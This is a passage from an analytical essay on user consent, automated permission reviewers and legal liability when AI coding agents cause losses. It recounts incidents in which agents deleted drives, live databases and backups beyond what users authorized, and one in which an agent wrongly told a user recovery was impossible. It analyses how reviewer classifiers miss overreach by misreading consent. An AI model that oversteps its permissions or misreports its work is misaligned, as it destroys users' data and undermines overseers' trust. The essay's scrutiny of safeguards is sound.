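Non-waivable confirmations require the least foresight, because the software can tell the user what is about to happen. A prompt reading "This will erase everything on drive D:" would very likely have saved Tassos's files. Craig, however, might have seen only a request to run a cleanup script, which was what he wanted. Davidov's case is even harder for this position. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* says that Cowork always asks permission before permanently deleting files, and it did ask Davidov, but the request described the wrong files. The software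 therefore has to inspect the files to write the confirmation, for instance by counting the photographs in the folder, rather than rely on the agent's description of them.

### Whether publicity informs later users

By the time Craig lost his files, the press had been covering similar losses for more than a year. Fortune (2026) writes that Yue was the most talked-about person at Meta for one day in February. Someone who followed technology news in autumn 2026 would almost certainly have heard that agents delete things. Some readers drew a practical lesson. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes one commenter who decided after Yue's post to stick to "supervised use" for now.

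But losses of the same kind continued. @IT describes a case from December 2025, soon after Tassos lost his drive, in which a user asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old project. Claude Code ran a deletion command on the user's entire home directory, and the lost data included the Mac's password store. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that a user lost the whole C: drive to Antigravity on 21 July 2026. In another post there, *Antigravity Delete My C*, a user says this has now happened to them twice. The first time, they lost many projects and the recovery phrases for a cryptocurrency wallet.

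These forum posts are unverified, and they can't show that publicity has no effect, because anyone who read about Tassos and moved their files to safety would have no loss to report. But the case of the user who lost a drive twice suggests that even firsthand knowledge of a danger isn't always enough to avoid it.

What people learn from publicity also depends on which losses become news. The well-known stories are mostly about deletions, which the victim usually notices at once. In the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys. In 8% of the cases where the user's awareness was known, the affected user never found out, typically because the leak was silent, and so couldn't warn anyone. The website's owner could have read all the well-known stories and still had little reason to think about her customer list.

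Vendors also learn from publicity, probably more than users do. A user may see one headline, while a vendor receives complaints about its product on its own forum. After the first report of a lost drive, Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating, so it could hardly call a later loss of the same kind unforeseeable. On Millum and Bromwich's view, withholding a known risk undermines consent, and each published incident makes it harder for a vendor to say it didn't know. So the longer such losses continue, the more a vendor should disclose about them when users choose a mode, whatever those users may have read elsewhere.

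### Missing backups

Many people who replied to Craig blamed him for the loss. Reddit's automatic summary of the more than 1,400 responses called it "a major skill issue" because he had no remote copy of his work. Craig partly agreed. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* quotes an archived copy of his post, in which he admits, "I was not properly using GitHub or another method for immediate corrections".

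If the user had copied the project to another machine every night, he would have lost a day's work at most, although the backup would not have stopped the script. The agent's mistake made the files disappear, and he could not recover them without a backup, so it is reasonable to say that the mistake and the missing backup both contributed to the harm.

Expecting users to keep backups is also fairer than expecting them to predict what an agent will do. Disks fail, thieves steal laptops, and people delete their own files by mistake. A user only has to foresee that she might lose files somehow, and keeping backups protects her against all these causes.

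It is hard to know what counts as a backup. Craig had a Git repository, which many developers rely on to restore earlier versions of their work. But his was on the same computer, and the script deleted the repository's stored contents along with the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. Claude Code has an undo feature, but it doesn't cover files deleted by shell commands, according to the documentation cited in Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*. Someone who relied on either had taken a precaution, but it didn't protect against this kind of deletion.

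Professionals make the same mistake. In March 2026 Claude Code deleted a developer's live database, which held two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots he could have restored it from. Readers of Tom's Hardware disagreed about who was to blame. One wrote that "backups are a must", with or without AI. Another compared the agent to a friend's child who is good with computers, and said that neither should be able to destroy anyone's data. Both can be right, since the developer could have kept a copy where the agent couldn't delete it, and the agent should not have deleted the database.

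Hindsight can also make people too harsh or too lenient. Lemkin believed the agent when it said recovery was impossible, but The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included the database. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that ordinary recovery tools failed before Apple's support staff helped Davidov restore his photographs through iCloud. Both men had a way to recover their data without realising it. If they escape the criticism that Craig received, it is partly because they were lucky.

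How much a user is to blame for not having a backup should depend on what they could be expected to know. A professional developer with 48,000 files and no remote copy has ignored standard advice in his field. A hobbyist who has just started programming, perhaps because an advertisement invited her to, may think that saving a file is enough. The vendor is better placed than she is to prevent the loss, because its software can often check whether a project has a remote copy before the agent deletes anything.

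However, carelessness is not consent, just as leaving a bicycle unlocked is not giving it away. Craig's lack of a backup is a reason to hold him responsible for part of the loss, and how large a part is a question for law and contract. It doesn't show that he let the agent delete his live files, which he had told it to leave alone. Tassos, who did have copies of most of what he lost, still thought that "the responsibility is shared" between the user who trusts such a tool and the company that builds it without guardrails.

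Even perfect backups would not have reduced some losses. Once the website owner's customer list was public, for example, having copies of it would not have helped her.

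## Whether an automated reviewer can tell what the user authorized

In auto mode, a second model was the last check before the website owner's customer list went public. It had to decide whether "tidy this project and publish it" authorized the deploy command. Every reviewer mode relies on a model to make such decisions.

### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lets the agent read files and search the code without review, and applies any narrow allow-rules the user has written. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. The exceptions are certain protected paths, which the agent can write to automatically only in bypass mode and a few planning sessions. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to connected services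 and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through it before giving a final verdict. It is instructed to check the action against a list of block rules, then look for an exception, then decide whether the user authorized the action.

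Under the rule for reading authorization, anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Even "Can we fix this?" counts only as a question, so it doesn't authorize a fix.

Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, the commands and other operations it proposes to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so they can't sway the verdict, and the results of earlier commands, which may contain hostile text. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. The classifier caught the most overreach when it saw only the tool calls, but then it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

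But the classifier has little information about what a command affects. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In the website owner's case, it would have received the deploy command but not the contents of the folder. Unless a command or file name mentioned customers, nothing in its input would have shown that publishing the site meant publishing their addresses. In August, Anthropic described giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public.

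An agent can also hand part of a job to a second agent. In the second agent's session, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's message normally would, so whatever it asks for would look authorized. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction at the handoff, when the classifier can still tell that it came from an agent and not from the user.

A single block doesn't stop the session, but repeated blocks bring back the manual prompts, or end the run if a script started the agent and nobody is there to answer them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code denies the action if the review fails to return a verdict.

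### Reviewers in Codex and Kiro

OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged. Codex's reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's. It receives the agent's visible updates and command output, and it can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. In principle, it could have looked in the owner's folder and found the customer list. But it would also have read the agent's own account of what it was doing, which Anthropic chose to withhold from Claude Code's reviewer.

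OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the automated reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorized them.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and asked users about the remaining three, instead of all 720.

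Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer seldom blocks requests people would allow, but its approvals could still be wrong, because people also approve dangerous commands.

Amazon's Kiro adds a third verdict, which is to ask the user.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | Actions that no user rule covers |
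| Verdicts | Allow or block | Allow or block | Allow, block or ask the user |
| After repeated blocks | Manual prompts after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The current turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Prompts after 3 blocked steps in a row |
| Overreach it missed in the vendor's test | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | No figure in the launch post |

The two miss rates don't show that Codex's reviewer is better, because OpenAI generated its test cases and Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions.

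Kiro's third verdict, asking the user, seems the natural response to an ambiguous request, since only the user knows what she meant. According to Giri and Raina, the reviewer blocked fewer than 1% of the actions it reviewed, so it asked the user more often than it refused. But the design works only if the model can detect its own uncertainty. Yan tested a related ability in a classifier that labeled agents' tools by what they do, such as sending or deleting. Over repeated runs, it labeled five of ten difficult tools inconsistently. Yet only three of the 120 tools in the full set fell below the confidence level at which the system would ask the user.

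Yan also simulated rules forbidding each kind of action. The classifier let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Sorting tools is a different task from interpreting a request, so these figures don't apply directly to Kiro. They do suggest that a reviewer can be confidently wrong and so never ask the user. Even a user who is asked may approve the action, as Yan's participants did for 46% of the overreach the model referred to them.

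### Recognizing danger and misreading consent

In March 2026, Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases of overreach. In each of the 52, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

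The final false-alarm rate is fairly precise, since 0.4% of 10,000 actions is about 40. The miss rate is much less certain, since 17% of 52 cases is only about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Even that interval is reliable only if the 52 cases are typical. Somebody had noticed every one of them, and overreach that nobody notices may also be harder for a model to catch.

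The second stage reviews only what the first has blocked, so the gap between 6.6% and 17% consists of dangerous actions that the first stage stopped and the second released after reasoning about them. These actions account for about three fifths of the misses.

Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one example, a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes to colleagues. The agent tried to force-push, which would overwrite the shared history, and the classifier treated the user's request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action.

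On Dougherty's account of the scope of consent, more evidence is needed when a misunderstanding would be more serious. "Clean up the PR" may be enough evidence for fixing a typo but not for overwriting colleagues' work. The classifier found some evidence of consent but didn't check whether it was enough for an action this dangerous. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

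Better models may help. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risks and working out what users intended. Anthropic ran its March tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and has since made the newer Sonnet 5 the default classifier. Auto mode's 89% block rate in the later experiment with paid testers doesn't show that the problem has gone away, because the commands were clearly dangerous and presumably nothing the testers had said looked like permission for them. The experiment therefore mainly tested the part of the job that the classifier already did well.

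A reviewer can also be right that the user wanted a command but miss what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes "consequence-aware" approval for coding agents and runs its comparisons in a test environment that undoes any command the reviewer blocks. A similar safeguard would help by letting a reviewer examine the changes a command had made before deciding whether to keep them.

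### A test built from ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode for this weakness. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests, each for one of four chores: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting faulty services, or deleting stored files. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many things they might cover, and how much harm a mistake would do. One request ranges from "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" at its clearest to "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" at its vaguest.

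For each request, a fixed list set out which targets the user had authorized. The agent attempted 253 changes.

| | All changes | Changes the classifier reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 253 | 160 |
| Unauthorized changes allowed | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |
| Authorized changes blocked | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 changes were edits to project files, which skip review by design, and 51 of them were unauthorized. Version control is a reasonable safeguard for source code but a weaker one for files that record the state of a running system, as these did.

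Auto mode was only slightly safer than bypass mode on these chores, with the agent completing 32.8% of them safely compared with 29.7%. The classifier helped most with restarting services, where safe completions rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. It made no difference for branches, where it allowed 17 of 22 unauthorized changes. Yet Anthropic gives a vague request to clean up branches as an example of something auto mode would block.

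Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. They placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, while Anthropic measured overreach that arose in ordinary work. They also tested Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since changed both the model and the rules. Another Claude model graded the changes, though a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44.

The false-alarm rate may overstate the classifier's errors. If a user remarks that her job "could use attention", the benchmark counts cancelling that job as authorized. Anthropic's instructions distinguish questions from directives, and a cautious classifier could reasonably treat this remark like the question "can we fix this?" and flag the cancellation. The benchmark would then record a false alarm even though the classifier had followed its instructions.

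That doesn't excuse the misses, because a stricter reading of the requests would also have blocked more of the unauthorized changes. The study is good evidence that auto mode in April handled ambiguous requests about shared systems badly. Anthropic's 17% therefore shouldn't reassure users who make such requests, and they are the users who most need a reviewer that interprets their requests well.

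### The flagged sessions

The best figures from real use still come from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had a lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it examined or how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If auto mode sessions were 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session. A difference that large is plausible, because auto mode lets the agent work for longer, and longer sessions contain more actions that could raise a flag.

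The model that graded the sessions also had to judge whether the user had asked for the harmful action, and Anthropic's classifier tends to get that judgment wrong. If both models treat "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, the classifier lets the force-push through and the grader records it as something the user requested, so it doesn't count against auto mode. This error hides fewer harmful actions in manual sessions, where they went through for other reasons, such as a tired user clicking yes. Having people grade a sample of the sessions could show how large the effect is.

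The comparison is therefore some evidence that auto mode does no worse than manual approval as people practise it, but it is little evidence of how often the classifier correctly identifies what a user authorized.

### The actions or the reviewer's judgment

When a user turns on a reviewer mode, she might be consenting only to the actions her request covers, which the reviewer then has to estimate. Or she might be consenting to the reviewer's judgment, so that any action it allows counts as permitted.

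On the second reading, the reviewer's decisions are binding even when they are wrong, like a tennis umpire's calls, and users who agreed to the review can't reject them. Anthropic's launch post encourages this reading by describing Claude as making permission decisions on the user's behalf.

Anthropic counted nine cases in which its reviewer let an unauthorized action through. It could not have done so if the reviewer's approval made an action authorized, so it was treating what the user authorized as a fact that the reviewer can get wrong. A defender could reply that an umpire's call can be wrong and still stand. But umpires' calls stand because a match needs a final score, and neither player employs the umpire. A deleted folder doesn't need a final ruling in the same way, and the company that supplies the agent usually supplies the reviewer too.

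A user's approval also differs from the reviewer's because it can grant a permission that didn't exist before. Under Anthropic's instructions, the classifier can only check whether the user has already given permission. The term "reviewer swap" is accurate about the sandbox, but it obscures this difference.

The most reasonable view is that the website's owner has accepted a risk of error. Someone who takes a blood test accepts that the laboratory sometimes makes mistakes, but they don't agree to treatment for a disease they don't have. The owner can't complain merely that a model decided routine questions for her, at least if she chose the mode herself. But she can still say that she never permitted publishing the customer list, whatever the reviewer concluded.

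Users can't accept a risk without some idea of what it is. Anthropic warned at launch that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier lacked context, which is a good description of the main weakness. In the current documentation, Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends it for tasks where users trust the general direction. The website's owner did trust the general direction, since she wanted the site tidied and published, but her loss came from a detail.

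She also accepted a reviewer that changes over time. Someone who read the March results and found them acceptable now has a different model applying different rules. Recent versions of Claude Code let users choose which model acts as the classifier, but few people probably know the setting exists.

### Checking and correcting the reviewer

An automated reviewer's written rules are easier to examine than its individual decisions. OpenAI publishes the policy for Codex's reviewer and lets users replace it, and a command in Claude Code prints its classifier's default rules. But most of the actions Claude Code's classifier allows pass at the first stage, which gives a one-word answer, leaving no written reasons to check afterwards.

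In some products, people may not know that a model is making the decision. Michael and Roesner took the email draft that Claude created under "Needs approval" as a sign that the chatbot sometimes applies an automated reviewer without telling the user. They argue that an agent must disclose when and how a model decides on permissions. Kiro's command-line version does this by marking steps that a model approved as "Approved for you".

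Anthropic supplies both the agent and the classifier, and it decides how cautious the classifier should be. In its March tests, the classifier's second stage cut false alarms from about 850 per 10,000 ordinary actions to 40, but raised the share of overreaching actions it missed by about ten percentage points. Most users would probably make the same trade, but a researcher with the only copy of her data might not, and Anthropic made it for her. The company also gains when people use auto mode. It reports that business customers who adopted the mode ship about 25% more pull requests.

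The tests can be honest despite this conflict of interest. Anthropic published the 17% and called it "the honest number", and a vendor whose agent destroys customers' work will lose customers. But a vendor may be inclined to read its data generously. At Gusto, another of Anthropic's showcase customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, sessions averaging 26 actions would produce that many blocks even if the agent never overreached.

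Outside checks are still scarce. Adversarial tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers have found misses, but the companies ran or commissioned those tests themselves. The programmer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the security results that Anthropic published in August. AmPermBench provides only part of what he asked for, because it covers ambiguous requests but not attacks.

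Users can correct a reviewer's mistakes in several ways. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how to name trusted repositories and web domains and how to change the default block and allow rules. When Kiro's reviewer returns a blocked action to the user, she can allow or deny it once or make a rule for the future. Codex lets her retry a single denied action, but its reviewer applies to every tool in the session, so she can't use it for shell commands while answering requests from her email program herself.

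Most of these corrections begin with a block, because users can see mistaken blocks. Suppose, for illustration, that ten actions in 10,000 are overreach. At the March rates, the classifier would stop about eight of them and 40 harmless actions, so five in every six blocks would be mistakes. A user who sees these mistakes will reasonably add exceptions. The two cases of overreach that get through produce no message, so she has no reason to tighten the rules until she discovers the damage. Over time, these corrections will make the reviewer more permissive, even if it was already missing too much overreach.

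A vendor could offset this by listing, at the end of each session, the risky actions the reviewer allowed and the words it took as permission. Claude Code's second stage already reasons about the actions it releases, which provides much of the material for such a list. An entry such as "Allowed a force-push because you said 'Clean up the PR'" would take a few seconds to read. A user who hadn't meant that could write a rule making the agent ask next time, and perhaps recover the overwritten work while a colleague still had a copy.

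## Who bears the loss under law and contract

If nobody can recover the overwritten work, someone has to bear the loss. Whether the user consented doesn't settle who, because the law applies different tests. Contract law can hold her to a term she never read, as long as she had fair notice of it and did something that counts as acceptance. Other rules give her rights that she can't sign away, even if she understands exactly what she is giving up.

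Birhane (2026), a study of six generative AI services' terms from an EU consumer's standpoint, notes that such terms are legally binding although people don't understand them well. Anthropic's terms for users who contract with its Irish company apply to anyone who agrees to them or, "in the absence of such agreement", uses the service, though few ethicists would call using the service without agreeing to the terms consent.

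### What users accept in the vendors' terms

Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code and Cowork on the Free, Pro and Max plans. It applies its commercial terms to the Team and Enterprise plans and to developers who use Claude through its API.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning whatever Claude does on her behalf. She acknowledges that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and that she should not rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. The second acknowledgement is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which exists so that she doesn't have to check each action. Anthropic supplies the service "as is", without warranties, and excludes liability for every kind of damage, including damage from its own negligence. If a court holds it liable anyway, the terms cap what she can recover. Each of these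 clauses applies only as far as the law allows.

The user also promises to indemnify Anthropic, which means covering its costs if her use of the service leads to a claim against it. If the customers on the leaked address list sued Anthropic, the company could try to recover its costs from the website's owner.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumers outside Europe, are somewhat milder. They exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost data, and require only businesses to indemnify OpenAI. But OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add duties for people who use its agent features. The user must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing what the agent does. She is responsible for transactions made on her behalf and must take any payment errors to her bank or payment provider.

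These terms are typical. Loyal Agents compared the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as they stood in April 2026 and found that all four made the user bear the risk of relying on the product. None expressly accepted the duty of loyalty that Solove proposes. OpenAI's agreement for businesses also states that OpenAI is not the customer's agent.

The table shows how little someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover under the caps. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement its commercial contract.

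| Terms | Cap on liability | Most this customer could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |
| OpenAI, consumer (outside Europe) | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Google, consumer | Twelve months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Anthropic, commercial, for beta and preview features | Twelve months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less | $240 |

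The cap on preview features affects large customers most. A company that pays $2,000 a month could recover at most $1,000, or two weeks' fees. Auto mode began as a research preview on the Team plan. Under the current wording, teams that try a feature at that stage have the least protection if it fails.

### Whether the agent had authority

Vendors describe agents as acting "on your behalf", which is the language of agency law. Agency law governs when one person, the agent, can create obligations for another, the principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law published in 2006, says that an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that the principal wants him to act as he does. This authority extends to steps necessary or incidental to the principal's goals, as the agent reasonably understands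 them.

This test closely resembles Dougherty's evidence account of the scope of consent and would give much the same answers about the old branches. Davis Wright Tremaine distinguishes express authority, such as an instruction to buy two tickets to a named concert for up to $400 each, from implied authority, which leaves the agent some discretion in carrying out a task.

If a human assistant makes a deal that goes beyond his authority, it usually doesn't bind the principal unless she gave the other side reason to think he had that authority (lawyers call this apparent authority). She can also recover her losses from the assistant.

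Neither protection applies straightforwardly to software. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a legal person, and its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same position as someone whose equipment has failed. A shopkeeper whose faulty fax machine orders 100 boxes instead of 10 can't argue that the machine exceeded its authority.

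The commentary was written long before programs could interpret a request, so courts may take a different view. In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that courts had yet to apply agency principles to autonomous AI systems. Rida argues that under European rules, a purchase outside the user's clear instructions would not bind the user, subject to apparent authority, and that the user's remedy would then be against the company that supplied the tool. This is one commentator's reading, not a ruling. If courts treat an AI agent like a human agent, users gain a defence that they lack if courts treat it as equipment.

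Actual authority matters when an employee chooses the mode. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid anyone to accept them for an organization without legal authority to bind it. An employee who turns on bypass mode against company policy has no actual authority to accept that risk for her employer. But if the agent then damages a customer's property, the employer will usually have to pay, because the law generally holds employers liable for their employees' carelessness on the job.

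### When a user has assumed the risk

A vendor accused of carelessness might argue that the user assumed the risk. American courts recognize two versions of this defence, which require very different things of the user.

In the express version, she agrees beforehand not to hold the other side liable. Courts often enforce such agreements for gyms and ski slopes, and it rarely matters whether she thought hard about the danger. But in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form that Hugo Tunkl had signed when he entered a Los Angeles hospital, releasing it from liability for negligence. The court reasoned that the hospital provided an essential service and patients were in no position to bargain. A coding agent is much less essential than a hospital, so *Tunkl* would probably not help most users today. It might help more if people came to need agents for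 banking or public services.

The implied version has no written agreement, so the defendant has to show that the person actually knew of the particular risk, understood it, and went ahead voluntarily. The leading illustration is *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), in which a man broke his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island that threw people off their feet. Judge Cardozo held that he couldn't recover damages because he had watched others fall before he stepped on. Cardozo added that the result could differ if the danger were obscure, or so serious that a visitor would assume someone had taken precautions against it.

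The exception fits several of the known losses better than the rule does. Vonk, who accepted responsibility for any mishap, resembles the man on the Flopper. But Tassos expected the model to avoid serious mistakes, and a hobbyist might assume that Google had taken precautions against a command that erases a whole drive. It is even harder to say that a user assumed the risk if she never noticed that her session had started in auto mode.

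Many states no longer treat implied assumption of risk as a complete defence. They compare the two sides' fault and reduce the damages, which suits cases like Craig's. A user without a backup might lose a third of her claim instead of all of it.

However, vendors will normally rely on the express version, because every user has accepted written terms. The dialog for bypass mode, which asks the user to accept responsibility, gives Anthropic a second agreement to cite. If a court found the dialog too vague about deletion, it could still enforce the written terms.

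### Rights that a user cannot waive

Some statutes protect people regardless of what they have signed. Four could apply to a loss caused by an agent, but each is narrower than it first appears.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law that nearly every American state has adopted. Section 10 covers a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", such as an online shop's ordering system. She can cancel the transaction if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. To cancel, she must tell the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used or benefited from it. The parties cannot agree to drop this rule. But the rule was designed for people who type 100 instead of ten, and it doesn't mention a person whose own program makes the mistake. Under the same model law, two programs can form a contract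 even if no human reviewed what they did.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which governs debit cards and similar payments in the United States, limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers. Section 914 invalidates any advance waiver of her rights under the Act. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom she gave her card or code, unless she has already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. So if a consumer gives an agent her card details and then regrets a purchase it makes, the purchase probably doesn't count as unauthorized, in which case the vendor doesn't need a waiver from her.

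In the EU, the 1993 directive on unfair terms applies to standard contracts between businesses and consumers. A term the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to her detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind her, but the rest of the contract remains in force if it can work without that term. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when the business performs badly.

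A clause excluding all liability for an agent's actions is an obvious candidate. The vendor could answer that no one can predict every action of a language model, and that unlimited liability would make a $20 subscription impossible. Those reasons justify some limit, but they are a weaker justification for also requiring the user to check every action while selling a mode that spares the user from checking.

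The last of the four, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and no contract term can exclude or limit liability under it. For the first time, it covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only if the victim is an individual and the data are not used for professional purposes.

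It is meant to cover data like Davidov's family photographs. If the same thing had happened in the EU after that date and nobody had been able to restore the pictures, his family might have had a claim that no terms of service could block. But according to the preamble, there may be no financial loss if the victim can recover the data for free, for example from a backup. Since Davidov recovered everything, there would have been little to compensate.

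A claimant would also have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the agent was in bypass mode, the vendor would cite its warnings, which count, but under the directive's preamble a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. A data leak doesn't count as destruction under the directive, so the customers on the address list would have to claim under data-protection law instead.

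The starting date is also harder to apply to software. An agent that was on sale in November 2026 falls under the older directive, which has no rule on lost data. But the new directive treats a product as newly marketed after a substantial modification, which can include a software update. When an agent changes every few weeks, lawyers will probably argue over which version deleted the files and how much it differed from the last one.

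### What regulators and courts have said

Among regulators, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has addressed agents most directly. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law through its agent can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

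This guidance covers agents that businesses use to deal with customers, not who pays when a consumer's own agent goes wrong. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* describes separate CMA research that raises that question. The guidance does matter to small traders. If the website's owner let an agent answer refund requests and it refused valid ones, she couldn't refer her customers' complaints to Anthropic.

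Three weeks later, four British regulators, including the CMA, published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They warn readers not to take this foresight paper as current or future policy, but they agree in it that existing law applies to agents. Providers must meet the minimum standards of quality and fitness for purpose in the Consumer Rights Act 2015, and the Act's rules on unfair terms apply to the contracts under which consumers use agents.

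The paper also supports clear thresholds at which an agent must seek human approval, and gives payment details as one possible trigger. It suggests that well-chosen permissions could reduce "consent fatigue", its name for approval fatigue. The regulators therefore recognize the weakness of per-action approval, but they don't say how much weight a tired user's approval should carry in a dispute. They also expect that chains of interacting agents could make it harder for consumers to work out which company to complain to.

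The DRCF's paper mentions a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision binds no other court, but its reasoning matches the Restatement's view of a program as an instrument and supports holding the program's user responsible. The user was the airline in this case, but it could also be a consumer who sends an agent to a shop.

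A larger American case concerns whether a user's permission is enough for her agent to access someone else's website. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet agent had improperly accessed customers' accounts while disguising itself as a human visitor. Pattison and colleagues report that the preliminary injunction points towards a standard under which an agent needs authorization from both the user and the platform. The dispute isn't about losses to users, but a consumer whose agent shops on a site that bans agents may have to return a purchase to a shop that has a complaint against the agent's maker.

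### A consumer whose agent buys the wrong item

Suppose a woman in Ohio asks her agent to reorder "the printer cartridges I usually get". The agent charges $90 to her debit card for a set that fits a different printer.

If she objects that the order wasn't really hers, the shop will answer that it came from her account with her card, and that she chose to have a program do her shopping. On the Restatement's view, the shop is probably right. Section 10 would help her only if the ordering system gave no chance to correct the mistake, and most online shops show a review page before payment. Even without one, the section covers errors "made by the individual", and she made none. She could argue that if the program is merely her instrument, its errors are hers too. This argument has some logic, because the shop relies on the same premise to hold her to the order.

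Her bank probably doesn't have to refund her, since she gave the agent the card details. OpenAI tells users to take payment errors to their bank, but hers may owe her nothing for this kind of error. If she had paid by credit card, a dispute might still work in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that under the card networks' rules, the bank can pass a disputed charge back to the merchant unless the merchant can show that the customer authorized it. A shop with no record of what she told her agent may struggle to show that. A signed mandate naming the right cartridges would strengthen her case.

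The vendor has excluded liability for the agent's mistakes, and few people would bring a claim over $90 to test whether that exclusion is enforceable. The vendor's cap would not prevent full recovery, because $90 is below every figure in the table.

The same purchase would be much easier to undo in Britain or the EU, where consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. She wouldn't need to show that the agent erred or what she had authorized. Some purchases are exempt, including hotel bookings for specific dates, so if the agent had booked a room for the wrong weekend, she would again have to argue about authority and the fairness of the vendor's terms.

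### A developer whose database is erased

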